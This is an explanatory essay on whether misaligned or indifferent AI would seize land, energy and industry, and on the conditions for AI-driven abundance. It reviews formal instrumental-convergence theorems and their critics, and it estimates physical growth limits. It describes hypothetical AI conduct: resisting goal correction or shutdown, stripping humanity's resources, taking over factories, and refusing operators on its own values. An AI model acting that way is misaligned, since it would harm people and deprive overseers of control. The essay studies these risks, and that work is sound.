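# AI alignment, control of the world's resources, and the conditions for abundance

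## What is claimed about AI and the world's resources?

Two predictions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concern how the world's land, energy and raw materials will be used. In the first, an AI system far more capable than any person has goals that take no account of people. It uses the planet's farmland, metals and sunlight for those goals, and people die because too little of what they need is left. In the second, called the abundance scenario, AI does so much of the world's work, and so cheaply, that everyone could live well. The heads of several AI companies promote versions of this scenario.

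Both claims share a premise: machines could come to do science, engineering and production better than people, and could then rearrange the physical world on a scale that people cannot. They differ on what the machines would be trying to do and who would have a say in it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented both in a short paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He named disease, poverty and environmental destruction among the things a sufficiently advanced AI could eliminate, and a few lines later described an AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. He still thought that building advanced AI as soon as possible, "with great care", would keep the overall risk lowest, because it could protect people from other dangers, such as war fought with nanotechnology (machinery that assembles things molecule by molecule).

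Bostrom wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was only good at chess. A large corporation can do much that no single person can, but it does not qualify either because its parts are too loosely connected to count as one intellect.

In December 2026 AI falls short of that definition, but it now solves mathematical problems that the best people had failed to solve. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem related to the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic's rival OpenAI had already solved Navier–Stokes, another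 of the field's most prestigious problems, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October.

### Atoms, theorems and paperclips

The best-known statement of the darker prediction comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades. It appears in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", Yudkowsky wrote there, yet "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". (A more familiar wording, with "does not hate you", comes from a preprint of the chapter.)

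The sentence follows a longer argument in which Yudkowsky imagined a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a human one and has worked out how to build with molecules. It could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, which would kill everyone unless it took the effects on living things into account when choosing an arrangement. His point was about indifference. An agent is indifferent to something when the state of that thing makes no difference to how the agent ranks outcomes. For example, a builder who compares plots of land only by price and view is indifferent to the ants' nests on them, but doesn't hate the ants.

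In the next paragraph, which people seldom quote, Yudkowsky gave the same technology to a "Friendly" AI, his term for one that is safe and benevolent. That AI could solve any problem solvable by moving atoms or by creative thought. He described its power as "on the order of getting rid of disease, not getting rid of cancer". His scenarios of ruin and plenty differ only in the AI's goal.

He also hedged more than the famous sentence suggests. He warned that each added detail makes a story less probable but more convincing, and he described his own example of how an AI might get hold of nanotechnology as "strictly something I am thinking of". He thought the danger would be relatively mild if AI stopped at the level of a human genius. The claim about atoms therefore depends on the AI having a goal that leaves people out and enough power to take what it can use.

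In a story older than Yudkowsky's remark about atoms, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, killing humanity in the process. The entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, credits the idea only "possibly" to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and there seems to be no firmer record of its origin. Minsky does appear to have used a chess version in conversation around 1990, in which a machine trying to play perfectly might make it a subgoal to turn the universe's resources into computers. He had already made the general point in print, in an afterword to the science-fiction novella *True Names*, where he warned that it is dangerous to hand our wishes to computers and give up the duty of understanding exactly how they will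 carry them out (Minsky, 1984). The theorem story illustrates this danger because the request is innocent and the machine does what its user asked, but all the harm comes from how it does so.

The theorem in the example has now been proved and the solar system is intact, so the story was wrong if taken as a prediction about this theorem. The actual proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. The underlying argument is less affected, because it concerns a machine that is free to act as it chooses and has the power to do so. Claude, which worked with a mathematician, did not have control of the solar system. Yudkowsky took the news as a warning and called the theorem the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The general press also took up the question of whether superintelligence was now beginning, as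 in Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). Williams allowed that the ability to prove hard theorems may not extend very far beyond mathematics and coding.

The paperclip example comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper. He first uses it to illustrate that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence that served humanity with no urge to rebel, and he thought it just as possible to have one whose sole aim was to make as many paperclips as it could. Later he uses the example to illustrate an accident in which well-meaning programmers make a bad mistake in specifying the goal, and the system converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

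The reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips suit the thought experiment because nobody is at all likely to give an AI the goal of making them and because, unlike curing cancer or winning a war, that goal stirs no feelings. Pointing out that no sane company would build such an AI is therefore no objection. None of the stories is meant as a forecast of its details. A critic has to dispute the step from "the goal leaves people out" to "people lose what they need".

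When Yudkowsky put the argument to the economist Bryan Caplan, they disagreed at roughly that point. In Yudkowsky's version, a paperclip maximiser doesn't hate anyone, but leaving a person alive means forgoing the paperclips it could have made from the same atoms. Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". He wasn't sure whether he agreed with the rest of Yudkowsky's first premise, that intelligence can serve almost any goal, because he found it too full of jargon.

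### Goals, alignment and correction

A paperclip maximiser has one final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. Everything else it wants is an instrumental goal, wanted only as a means. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* gives the example of a machine that would make itself more intelligent in order to make more paperclips, though it places no value on intelligence itself. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, including resources. "Wants" here describes what a system's behaviour steers towards, as when we say that a company wants profit, and doesn't imply feeling.

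Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals and conduct match the wishes of the people it is meant to serve. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that people would not endorse. It can do so while working perfectly and without malice, as the paperclip maximiser does. A mostly aligned AI can still miss something people badly need.

The definition leaves open whose wishes count, so an AI could pass for aligned either by following its operators' intentions or by having good values of its own and acting on them. Suppose a mining company tells its AI to buy up the world's lithium so that its competitors can't get any. An AI that follows intentions would comply, while one with good values might refuse. Refusing would protect everyone else from a bad operator, but if the AI's values are slightly wrong, it may also refuse to let anyone correct them.

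Bostrom worried that the builders of a superintelligence might make it serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. He also worried that the AI might bring about a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to people now but has permanently lost something they need to flourish. As one partial remedy, he suggested having the AI work out what people would want if they had thought for longer and reasoned better, so that a clumsy instruction would do less damage.

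Another safeguard is correctability, called corrigibility in the technical literature, which lets people change an AI system's goals or switch it off. The paperclip maximiser lacks it, Bostrom argued, because an agent that judges each option by its present goal will judge a change of goal the same way. Changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips, so it resists. The same reasoning is reassuring when the goal is good, since somebody who truly cares about you also wants to go on caring. Because the first goal tends to persist, Bostrom put great weight on choosing it well. He limited the argument to an AI with a definite, explicitly stated top goal, and observed that human beings may not have one. Today's AI systems, which developers train on examples and feedback, may not have one either.

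### What it means to control resources

People who discuss "losing control" usually mean that an AI stops obeying or that its overseers can no longer restrain it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) think this is the wrong starting point because people ultimately care about outcomes. A farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a good harvest. For Chin and colleagues, people are in control when they can choose aims that are within reach but "not a foregone conclusion", and can count on meeting them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which comes whatever anyone does, and the winner of a fair lottery did not control the draw.

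Being in control then requires several things at once. A town that depends on a reservoir, for example, needs a council that can agree on a water level and revise it in a dry year. It also needs working gauges, officials who act on the readings, and valves that respond. Its pumps must be strong enough for the worst drought it will face (engineers in cybernetics call this "requisite variety"). And the firm that runs the pumps must not have reasons of its own to send the water elsewhere. If any of these conditions fails, the town can lose control of the water even if the reservoir is full and the town still owns it.

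Control over resources is the ability of people to decide how to use land, energy, materials, computing power and money, and to change those decisions later. If a country votes to hand its electricity grid to an AI system and can never take it back, its people have lost control of the grid, even though they chose to hand it over.

It follows that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence that people have produced with AI. People still decide the cases, but the courts can no longer serve their purpose. Chin and colleagues also cite AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which accidentally shut down parts of Amazon's cloud computing service while working on its code, disrupting communications around the world. Neither case is a takeover, in which AI systems gain power over people that people cannot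 take back. On this account, people might also keep control of their food supply, say, without being able to direct every AI that has a part in it.

The definition is very wide, covering both an overloaded court and an extinct species. Its authors acknowledge that losses of control in this sense have long been possible, so they ask in each case who has lost control, and at what level. For example, a retailer may lose control of its warehouses while the country it trades in keeps control of its food. For the world's resources, the losses that matter most are those that whole societies suffer and cannot reverse.

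### Death, powerlessness and concentrated ownership

People who argue about AI and resources often have different disasters in mind. The atoms sentence describes one in which people die because the AI kills them or uses up what they need to live.

In another, people survive but decide nothing. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky distinguished this from extinction and considered AIs that come to dominate the world economically and steer the future towards ends that people find worthless. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, distinguishes three forms of such disempowerment. AI systems might exercise power over people, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or play the key role in determining humanity's future. The third could happen while everyone remained healthy and well fed. People can therefore be prosperous after losing control of the world's resources,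 and counting the goods they consume would not reveal that loss.

People could also live well while a handful of people or firms own the land, power stations and computers. This could happen without misaligned AI, if the machines do as their owners tell them and goods are cheap. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence should benefit at least all humans, but he was fairly relaxed about the exact shares because, if the gains were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee "a very long and very good life". That seems right as long as the share is secure. People who live on what the owners choose to give them have abundance without control, and they could lose it if the owners change their minds.

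Better alignment does not remove all these dangers at once. An AI that obeyed a single company might leave that company owning nearly everything. An AI with excellent values that nobody could overrule might house and feed everyone, but people would still have no say over what happened to the land they lived on.

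## Why would an AI that bears no ill will take resources people need?

A chess program has a goal that doesn't involve people, yet no chess program has taken anyone's land. An indifferent AI would take people's land or electricity only if it had a reason to. Instrumental convergence would give it one, because whatever the AI's goal, it can achieve more of it with more energy, materials and computing power.

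In *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed this for "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system". He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts it. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot would play better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to get resources early, because it can then use them for longer and nobody else can use them in the meantime.

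Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. He defined a convergent instrumental goal as one that would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these things because they are useful. Most of the later dispute is about that inference.

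The thesis that such an AI would take resources people need is a prediction about the outcome. It doesn't require predicting each action a superintelligence will take along the way. Similarly, someone playing a very strong chess program can't guess its next move but can still be confident of losing.

### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a small mathematical model. The model's universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state. An agent holds a pool of resources and decides at each step how much to allocate to each region. The allocation determines which actions it can take there. An action can change the region's state, and it can use up resources or produce new ones. Resources here include technology and whatever the agent needs to reach a distant region.

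The agent scores each region's state at the time it stops acting, and chooses the strategy with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if it gives that region the same score in any state, so anything it does there serves only its goals elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's plain-language summary, *New paper*, stresses that the argument requires only indifference.

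A "cheap lunch" is a course of action within one region that gives back whatever it uses and yields something extra. The paper's example is a solar panel, which eventually produces more energy than it took to make. The formal definition is stricter, because it requires every step to preserve the resources it uses. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

Let H be the region where people live. Let *u* be the highest score the agent can reach in all the other regions without taking anything from H, and let *v* be its score in those regions under some plan that does use resources from H. Suppose that a cheap lunch in H can supply that plan, and that the lunch itself needs only resources the plan leaves idle. Two results follow.

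- Theorem 2: if the agent is indifferent to H and *v* > *u*, then every optimal strategy takes resources from H.
- Theorem 3: if the agent does care about H, let Δ be the gap between its score for the best possible state of H and its score for the worst. If *v* > *u* + Δ, then every optimal strategy still takes resources from H.

If an agent takes nothing from H, it scores at most *u* elsewhere, and at best it finds H in the state it likes most. If it carries out the plan, it scores *v* elsewhere, and at worst it leaves H in the state it likes least. This proves that when *v* is greater than *u* + Δ, the agent scores higher by carrying out the plan, even in that worst case.

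Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The theorems are still useful because a critic can now be asked which line is wrong. Theorem 3 guarantees only that the agent takes something from H. Whether it takes everything depends on whether each additional resource still helps it.

### The Bit Universe

In the paper's toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. A bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0.

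In the smallest interesting case, the agent gets one point for each 1 in region A, which starts as 0000. People live in region H, which has four bits that the agent could burn.

If the agent leaves H alone, it can burn only the bits in A. It twice burns one 0 to flip another and finishes with two 1s and two Xs, so *u* = 2. If it burns the four bits in H, it has enough energy to flip every 0 in A and finishes with four 1s, so *v* = 4. Theorem 2 therefore implies that an indifferent agent takes from H. In this example it takes all four bits, because sparing even one would lower its score in A by one point.

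Suppose instead that the agent places some value on each bit in H that it leaves unburned. The table gives its total score for two such values. (Burning one bit or three is never worthwhile, since the odd bit adds nothing in A.)

| Bits burned in H | 1s in A | Total if an unburned bit is worth 0.4 | Total if an unburned bit is worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
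| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

At 0.4 points per bit, the agent can care about H by at most 1.6 points, and it burns all of it. At 0.6 points per bit, the maximum is 2.4, and it leaves H untouched. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, because 4 > 2 + Δ holds exactly when Δ is less than 2. So an agent can care about people's region and still strip it, if it cares too little compared with what it would gain from the fuel.

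The agent in the table values H as people left it, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent values 1s in every region. Suppose H reads 0101, people need exactly that pattern, and the agent values a 1 in H as much as a 1 in A. The most 1s it can get across both regions is five, and every way of getting them burns or flips both of the 0s in H. People lose their pattern even though the agent cares about their region as much as any other. A high Δ protects people only if the agent wants roughly what they want, which is the problem of incomplete objectives.

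### Why more energy elsewhere is no answer

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. There is far more sunlight in space than on Earth, for example. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the machines could take the energy in space and ours as well, so what matters is whether our region would yield more resources than the machines would use to take it.

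This is easy to check in the Bit Universe. Suppose we enlarge A to a thousand 0s and add a region S, for space, with a hundred bits to burn that nobody needs. Using only S and A, the agent can reach 550 1s. If it also burns the four bits in H, it can reach 552. H now holds less than 4 per cent of the fuel outside A, but it is still worth two points, as it was before we added S, and the threshold for sparing H is also unchanged.

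Tipler's point would hold if A had only a hundred 0s. The fuel in S would flip all of them, so H would add nothing and *v* would equal *u*. Abundant resources elsewhere protect people when the agent can finish its goal before using them up, but a goal like "as many paperclips as possible" can never be finished.

The other way to block the conclusion is for people to defend H so well that burning each of its bits takes one unit of energy that the agent never gets back, which would leave no cheap lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it hard to believe that a superintelligence would have to spend that much, given how readily people themselves get a surplus out of the land. They allow that trade with people might be the most efficient way to get the resources, but only while the machine is not much stronger than humanity as a whole. That is a judgement about relative power, which the theorems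 don't establish because they assume that a cheap lunch exists.

### Turner's theorem and the trouble with counting goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues published the other main formal result in 2021. It concerns power in general, by which they mean an agent's ability to reach whatever states turn out to be valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad explains the theorem and then criticizes it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

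In a simplified case, an agent can switch itself off, or it can enter a room and settle in either of two states there. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. Switching off earns the 3 in two of them, and entering the room lets the agent earn it in the other four. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Roughly, if one choice opens up a copy of everything that another offers, then the first is better under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second is. In that sense "most" goals favour keeping options open, and being switched off closes nearly all of them.

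One of Thorstad's three complaints is that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, while the claim about resources is only a conjecture. Turner and colleagues extrapolated that agents that value later rewards almost as much as immediate ones (those with a discount factor close to 1) would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

He also thinks that a simple trick defeats the result. The trick replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has eight states and the room has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in eight rearrangements out of ten. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now choose to count sheep. Perhaps they would, and the danger is easy to fix. Or perhaps a clever agent would notice that Dreamland is much like being switched off,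 in which case counting states was never a good guide to what it would do about shutdown.

His last complaint seems to me the most damaging, or would if the theorem were the only support for the thesis.

An agent doesn't get its goals at random. Thorstad, for example, would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He would rob her if the values he places on those two actions were swapped, but it isn't mere luck that they aren't. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her also makes him no more dangerous. An AI that learns its values from reasonably good training is in a similar position.

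None of this touches Theorem 3, which doesn't count goals at all. It takes a single agent with a single set of goals and asks what that agent's best strategy is. (Thorstad argues against Benson-Tilsen and Soares only in a longer version of his paper, which he supplies on request.)

### "It would help" and "it will take it"

Thorstad's broader criticism does bear on the theorem. He separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far as to permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe requires the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he wants to be paid, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

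In the terms of Theorem 3, the bank's money makes *v* greater than *u* for Thorstad, but his Δ is larger than the difference. He can therefore accept the theorem but deny that an AI would meet its condition. Misalignment alone isn't enough, since an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but wouldn't take anyone's farm as a result. Thorstad describes two faults that would be serious enough. In "catastrophic underweighting" the AI cares far too little about human disempowerment, which makes Δ too small. In "rapid swamping" some other goal can grow valuable enough to outweigh that concern, which makes *v* − *u* too large.

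Thorstad expects AI developers to avoid both because the frightening examples involve crude goals or simple systems. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it collected keys and ignored the chests. Language models understand instructions much better. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

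That is some evidence that a model can tell what its instructions leave out. It is weak evidence about Δ, because the model gives up nothing by answering in a chat, and Theorem 3 concerns what an agent does when the stakes are high. Also, Δ depends only on the agent's goals, while *v* − *u* also depends on what the agent can do with the resources. A concern for people strong enough to restrain a weak system might therefore not restrain one with better technology, if its other goals can keep using the resources it takes. But Thorstad is right that someone has to argue for this, and that "power is useful" isn't enough to show it.

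### When taking more closes nothing off

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis but thinks it needs a more general basis. He objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model assumes a lot, including separate regions and particular rules for how resources move between them. In his own model, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events and maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He assumes that we know nothing about the agent's goals, so every outcome is equally likely to be the one it wants.

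Tarsney defines power as the range of probabilities over outcomes that an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose an option that offers everything another does and something more. If the option widens the agent's range in every direction, an agent with any preferences at all is practically certain to choose it, and will even run some risk to get it. Money, energy and computing power come close to widening the range in every direction, though Tarsney concedes that this takes "quite a bit of idealization".

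Tarsney's results give the thesis less support when a choice involves giving something up, as most real choices do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any outcome it likes and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to a quarter, with a twelfth for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one particular outcome prefers the first option, because it can reduce that outcome's probability to zero. An agent that only wants one particular outcome prefers the second, because the first would give it just a one-in-nine chance. It is unclear which option carries more power, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

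Tarsney agrees with Theorem 2 that an agent would take a cheap lunch in a region to which it is indifferent, since it keeps everything it cares about and gains more. He doubts the assumption that the lunch is cheap. In a world with many powerful actors, an AI that seized farmland would run great risks and lose options it might want to keep, so whether it did so would depend a good deal on its goals. But these trade-offs mostly disappear if an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects such power to tempt most agents of this kind, unless they are already doing very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it.

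He also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept any other's choice of toppings, then every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power does come at another's expense when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, or when they need the same barrel of oil, which can be burned only once.

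### Gallow's random desires

J. Dmitri Gallow is the most sceptical of these philosophers about resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence he calls Sia has desires picked at random from all possible desires. He then asks which choices this makes more likely.

Gallow begins with a gap in Bostrom's inference: an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help. Being a billionaire might help Gallow get what he wants, but he won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, if Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would just keep you waiting. Theorem 3 doesn't cover this case, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares score only the final state, so their agent loses nothing by taking longer. Once delay counts against a plan, a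 plan that starts by stripping H of resources may no longer beat one that leaves H alone.

Gallow's formal argument challenges a different assumption, that the agent cares only about how things end up and not about what it did to get there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares build this into their model, but Gallow thinks that real agents can care about both. A Sia that loves calculating the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt that work to repurpose humanity's atoms. If her desires are drawn at random and concern complete histories of the world, including her own choices, then she is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. Gallow does find biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later, but none towards acquiring resources.

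Sia's preference for later choices differs from a preference for survival, because it can lead her to risk death. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so if Sia picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play, other things being equal.

When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a reader described a world in which resources and technology buy more control later on, and expected most random desires to favour getting them early. Gallow replied that power-seeking plans gain from being more numerous but lose from being less predictable, and that he had no idea which effect would win in that world. The reader answered that comparing plans two at a time misses the point. If nine of ten complete plans begin with improving technology,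 and each plan is equally likely to be the favourite of Sia, the draft's hypothetical AI, then she would begin with technology nine times out of ten. The reader added that both of Gallow's effects disappear if the world is fully predictable and better technology makes each later action more effective without adding to the number of actions. Gallow's result still holds for pairs of plans, but that is much weaker than showing that Sia has no bias towards resources.

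It also matters what random desires are like. A Sia who separately values every detail of every possible history is almost never indifferent to H, so Theorem 2 hardly ever applies to her. But she is as likely to want H in ruins as to want it intact, so the people living there would still be at risk. A paperclip maximiser ignores nearly everything except the number of paperclips, and resources are most useful for that sort of goal. Whether the theorem or Gallow's result is the better guide depends on which kind of goal training produces, and we can't determine that from the mathematics. Gallow calls for empirical work on the desires that AI systems are likely to have. Tarsney remarks that even odds of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about".

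Two other papers question the thesis, but their objections don't apply to Theorem 3. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that existing accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal don't support a dangerous form of convergence. Theorem 3 doesn't need such an account because it compares total scores. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. That matters for correctability, but an agent that would let people change its goals could still strip H before they did.

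### Agents that do not maximise

Theorem 3 and Tarsney's results both assume an agent that always picks the option it ranks highest. Thorstad notes that future AI systems may not behave this way, and Tarsney is sceptical of the standard argument that enough optimisation will turn any agent into a maximiser. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that exact maximisation is impossible in any realistic environment. They still expect a powerful system that comes close to maximising to strip a region of its resources if it can work out how, but their model can't show when a limited system would start doing so.

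Because the argument assumes an AI that maximises, developers could try to build one that doesn't, instead of giving it exactly the right goals. The economist Herbert Simon proposed one such agent in 1956, a "satisficer" that accepts any plan good enough to meet a set threshold. In the Bit Universe, a satisficer whose threshold is two 1s can meet it with the fuel in A, without using H. But the rule also allows it to burn all of H, or to build a powerful maximiser and give it the job, because those plans meet the threshold too.

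## Could machines physically convert the planet, and how fast?

Theorem 3 assumes that an AI could get more from the region where people live than it would use up in taking it. Whether the Earth meets that condition and how long the work would take are engineering questions. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that disagreement about AI risk is mostly disagreement about speed. Cotra thinks many people who aren't especially worried expect AI to match human thinkers soon but to change the physical world very slowly.

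### What is worth taking

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the land people live on is too rich in energy for a powerful machine to ignore. Each square metre receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on it hold about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. They took both figures from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, who calculated the second in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) by assuming 10 kilograms of living matter per square metre and 10⁷ joules of recoverable energy per kilogram.

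Burning every living thing would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and it could be done only once. An AI that planned further ahead would want the land mainly for its sunlight.

Living matter is a concentrated source of carbon, but by Freitas's figures, carbonate rock holds about ten thousand times as much carbon as all living things. Human bodies hold roughly a ten-thousandth of the carbon in living things. Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms is therefore misleading if taken literally, because people's bodies are worth almost nothing as raw material, while their fields, water and power supply are worth much more.

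A machine that wants to grow quickly would probably gain most by taking over the industry that people have already built. Suppose an AI controls a thousandth of the world's factories, power stations and chip plants and can double that capacity every year. It would need ten years to match what exists today, and it could save those years by buying or seizing the rest. Yudkowsky said on the podcast Modern Wisdom that he expects a superintelligence to want its own infrastructure eventually, because people can switch off the data centres they run. His remarks are collected in *Foyle's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong.

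### Twelve or thirteen doublings

Freitas's book *Nanomedicine, Volume I* puts human energy use in 1998 at 1.2 × 10¹³ watts and the sunlight reaching the Earth at 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. Energy use has since risen to about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Earth reflects roughly 30 per cent of the sunlight and absorbs the rest, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is about 6,000 times as much power as people now use.

A factor of 6,000 is between 12 and 13 doublings, because 2¹² is 4,096 and 2¹³ is 8,192. Energy use has grown by about 1.8 per cent a year since 1998, a rate that doubles it every 38 years.

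| Energy use doubles every | Years until it equals a tenth of absorbed sunlight | Years until it equals all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 13 |
| 5 years | 46 | 63 |
| 38 years (the rate since 1998) | 350 | 480 |

At today's growth rate, converting the planet is a distant prospect, but at one doubling a year it could happen in the next decade. Steady doubling also leaves little warning. Three doublings before machines used all the sunlight, they would be using only an eighth of it, and most of the planet might still look normal.

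The last column somewhat overstates how much the machines could grow. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity would run out of room two or three doublings sooner, and most of the light falls on the sea.

### The heat limit

Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, however efficient the equipment is. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) explains that the Earth can get rid of extra heat only by radiating it into space, and that it has to be warmer to radiate more.

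The size of the effect follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, under which the power a body radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The Earth radiates to space like a body at 255 kelvin (−18°C). If it must shed a fraction *f* more heat, that temperature rises to 255 × (1 + *f*)^¼ kelvin. For small *f*, the warming is about 255*f*/4, or 64*f*, degrees.

So 10 per cent more heat would warm the planet by about 6 degrees, and twice the heat would warm it by about 48 degrees (the shortcut would give a higher figure, because it overstates the warming when *f* is large). Both figures leave out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which traps more heat. The heat from human energy use today adds only about a hundredth of a degree. The warming now under way comes from greenhouse gases.

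Energy sources differ in how much they add to the heat the Earth must radiate. Coal, oil, gas, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion add heat because they release energy stored in matter. Sunlight beamed down from collectors in orbit also adds heat, because it would otherwise have missed the planet. Solar panels on the ground, wind turbines and dams mostly use energy that sunlight would have turned into heat anyway, though a dark panel on pale sand or ice adds heat by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected.

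Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, modelled Earth-like planets whose inhabitants use about 1 per cent more energy each year. In their model, such planets become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy comes from the star or from the planet. The arithmetic above gives a similar figure, since energy use growing at 1 per cent a year increases 6,000-fold in about 870 years.

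An industry that keeps growing on Earth must therefore either cover more land or heat the planet. If it runs on solar power, it will take over farmland. If it runs on fusion, its waste heat could make farmland too hot for crops even if nothing is built there. Many machines can tolerate heat that people can't. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* sets its "Kelvin Limit" at the point where waste heat brings the surface to 100°C, but crops would fail long before that.

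Converting the planet is one way an AI could kill people without aiming to. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the podcast Hard Fork (*Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom*, 2025) that superintelligence would cause human extinction, either on purpose or as a side effect of its goals. The side effect is physically possible, but we can't tell from physics whether an AI would choose to stop short of it.

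### Robots that build robots

The top row of the table would require industry to grow far faster than it ever has. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) explains how that might happen once AI can do people's thinking for them. They wrote it for the research organisation Forethought and call it a rough note.

In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them, for example by using phones to watch them work and give advice. They guess that this would double each worker's output, and that better planning would triple each firm's output. Office workers displaced by AI might double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level before robots matter much.

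In the second stage, robots replace the workers. The system can reproduce itself if its factories can together make every part of every machine in it, including the robots. No single robot needs to be able to copy itself. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it, doubling would take about one year.

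- In 2022 the value that US manufacturers added was about half the value of the buildings and machines they used. If all of it had gone into more buildings and machines, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to one.
- A humanoid robot that costs $100,000, works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months. The cost of new factories stretches this to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one.

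These are loose estimates. In an appendix the same paper settles on "a few years".

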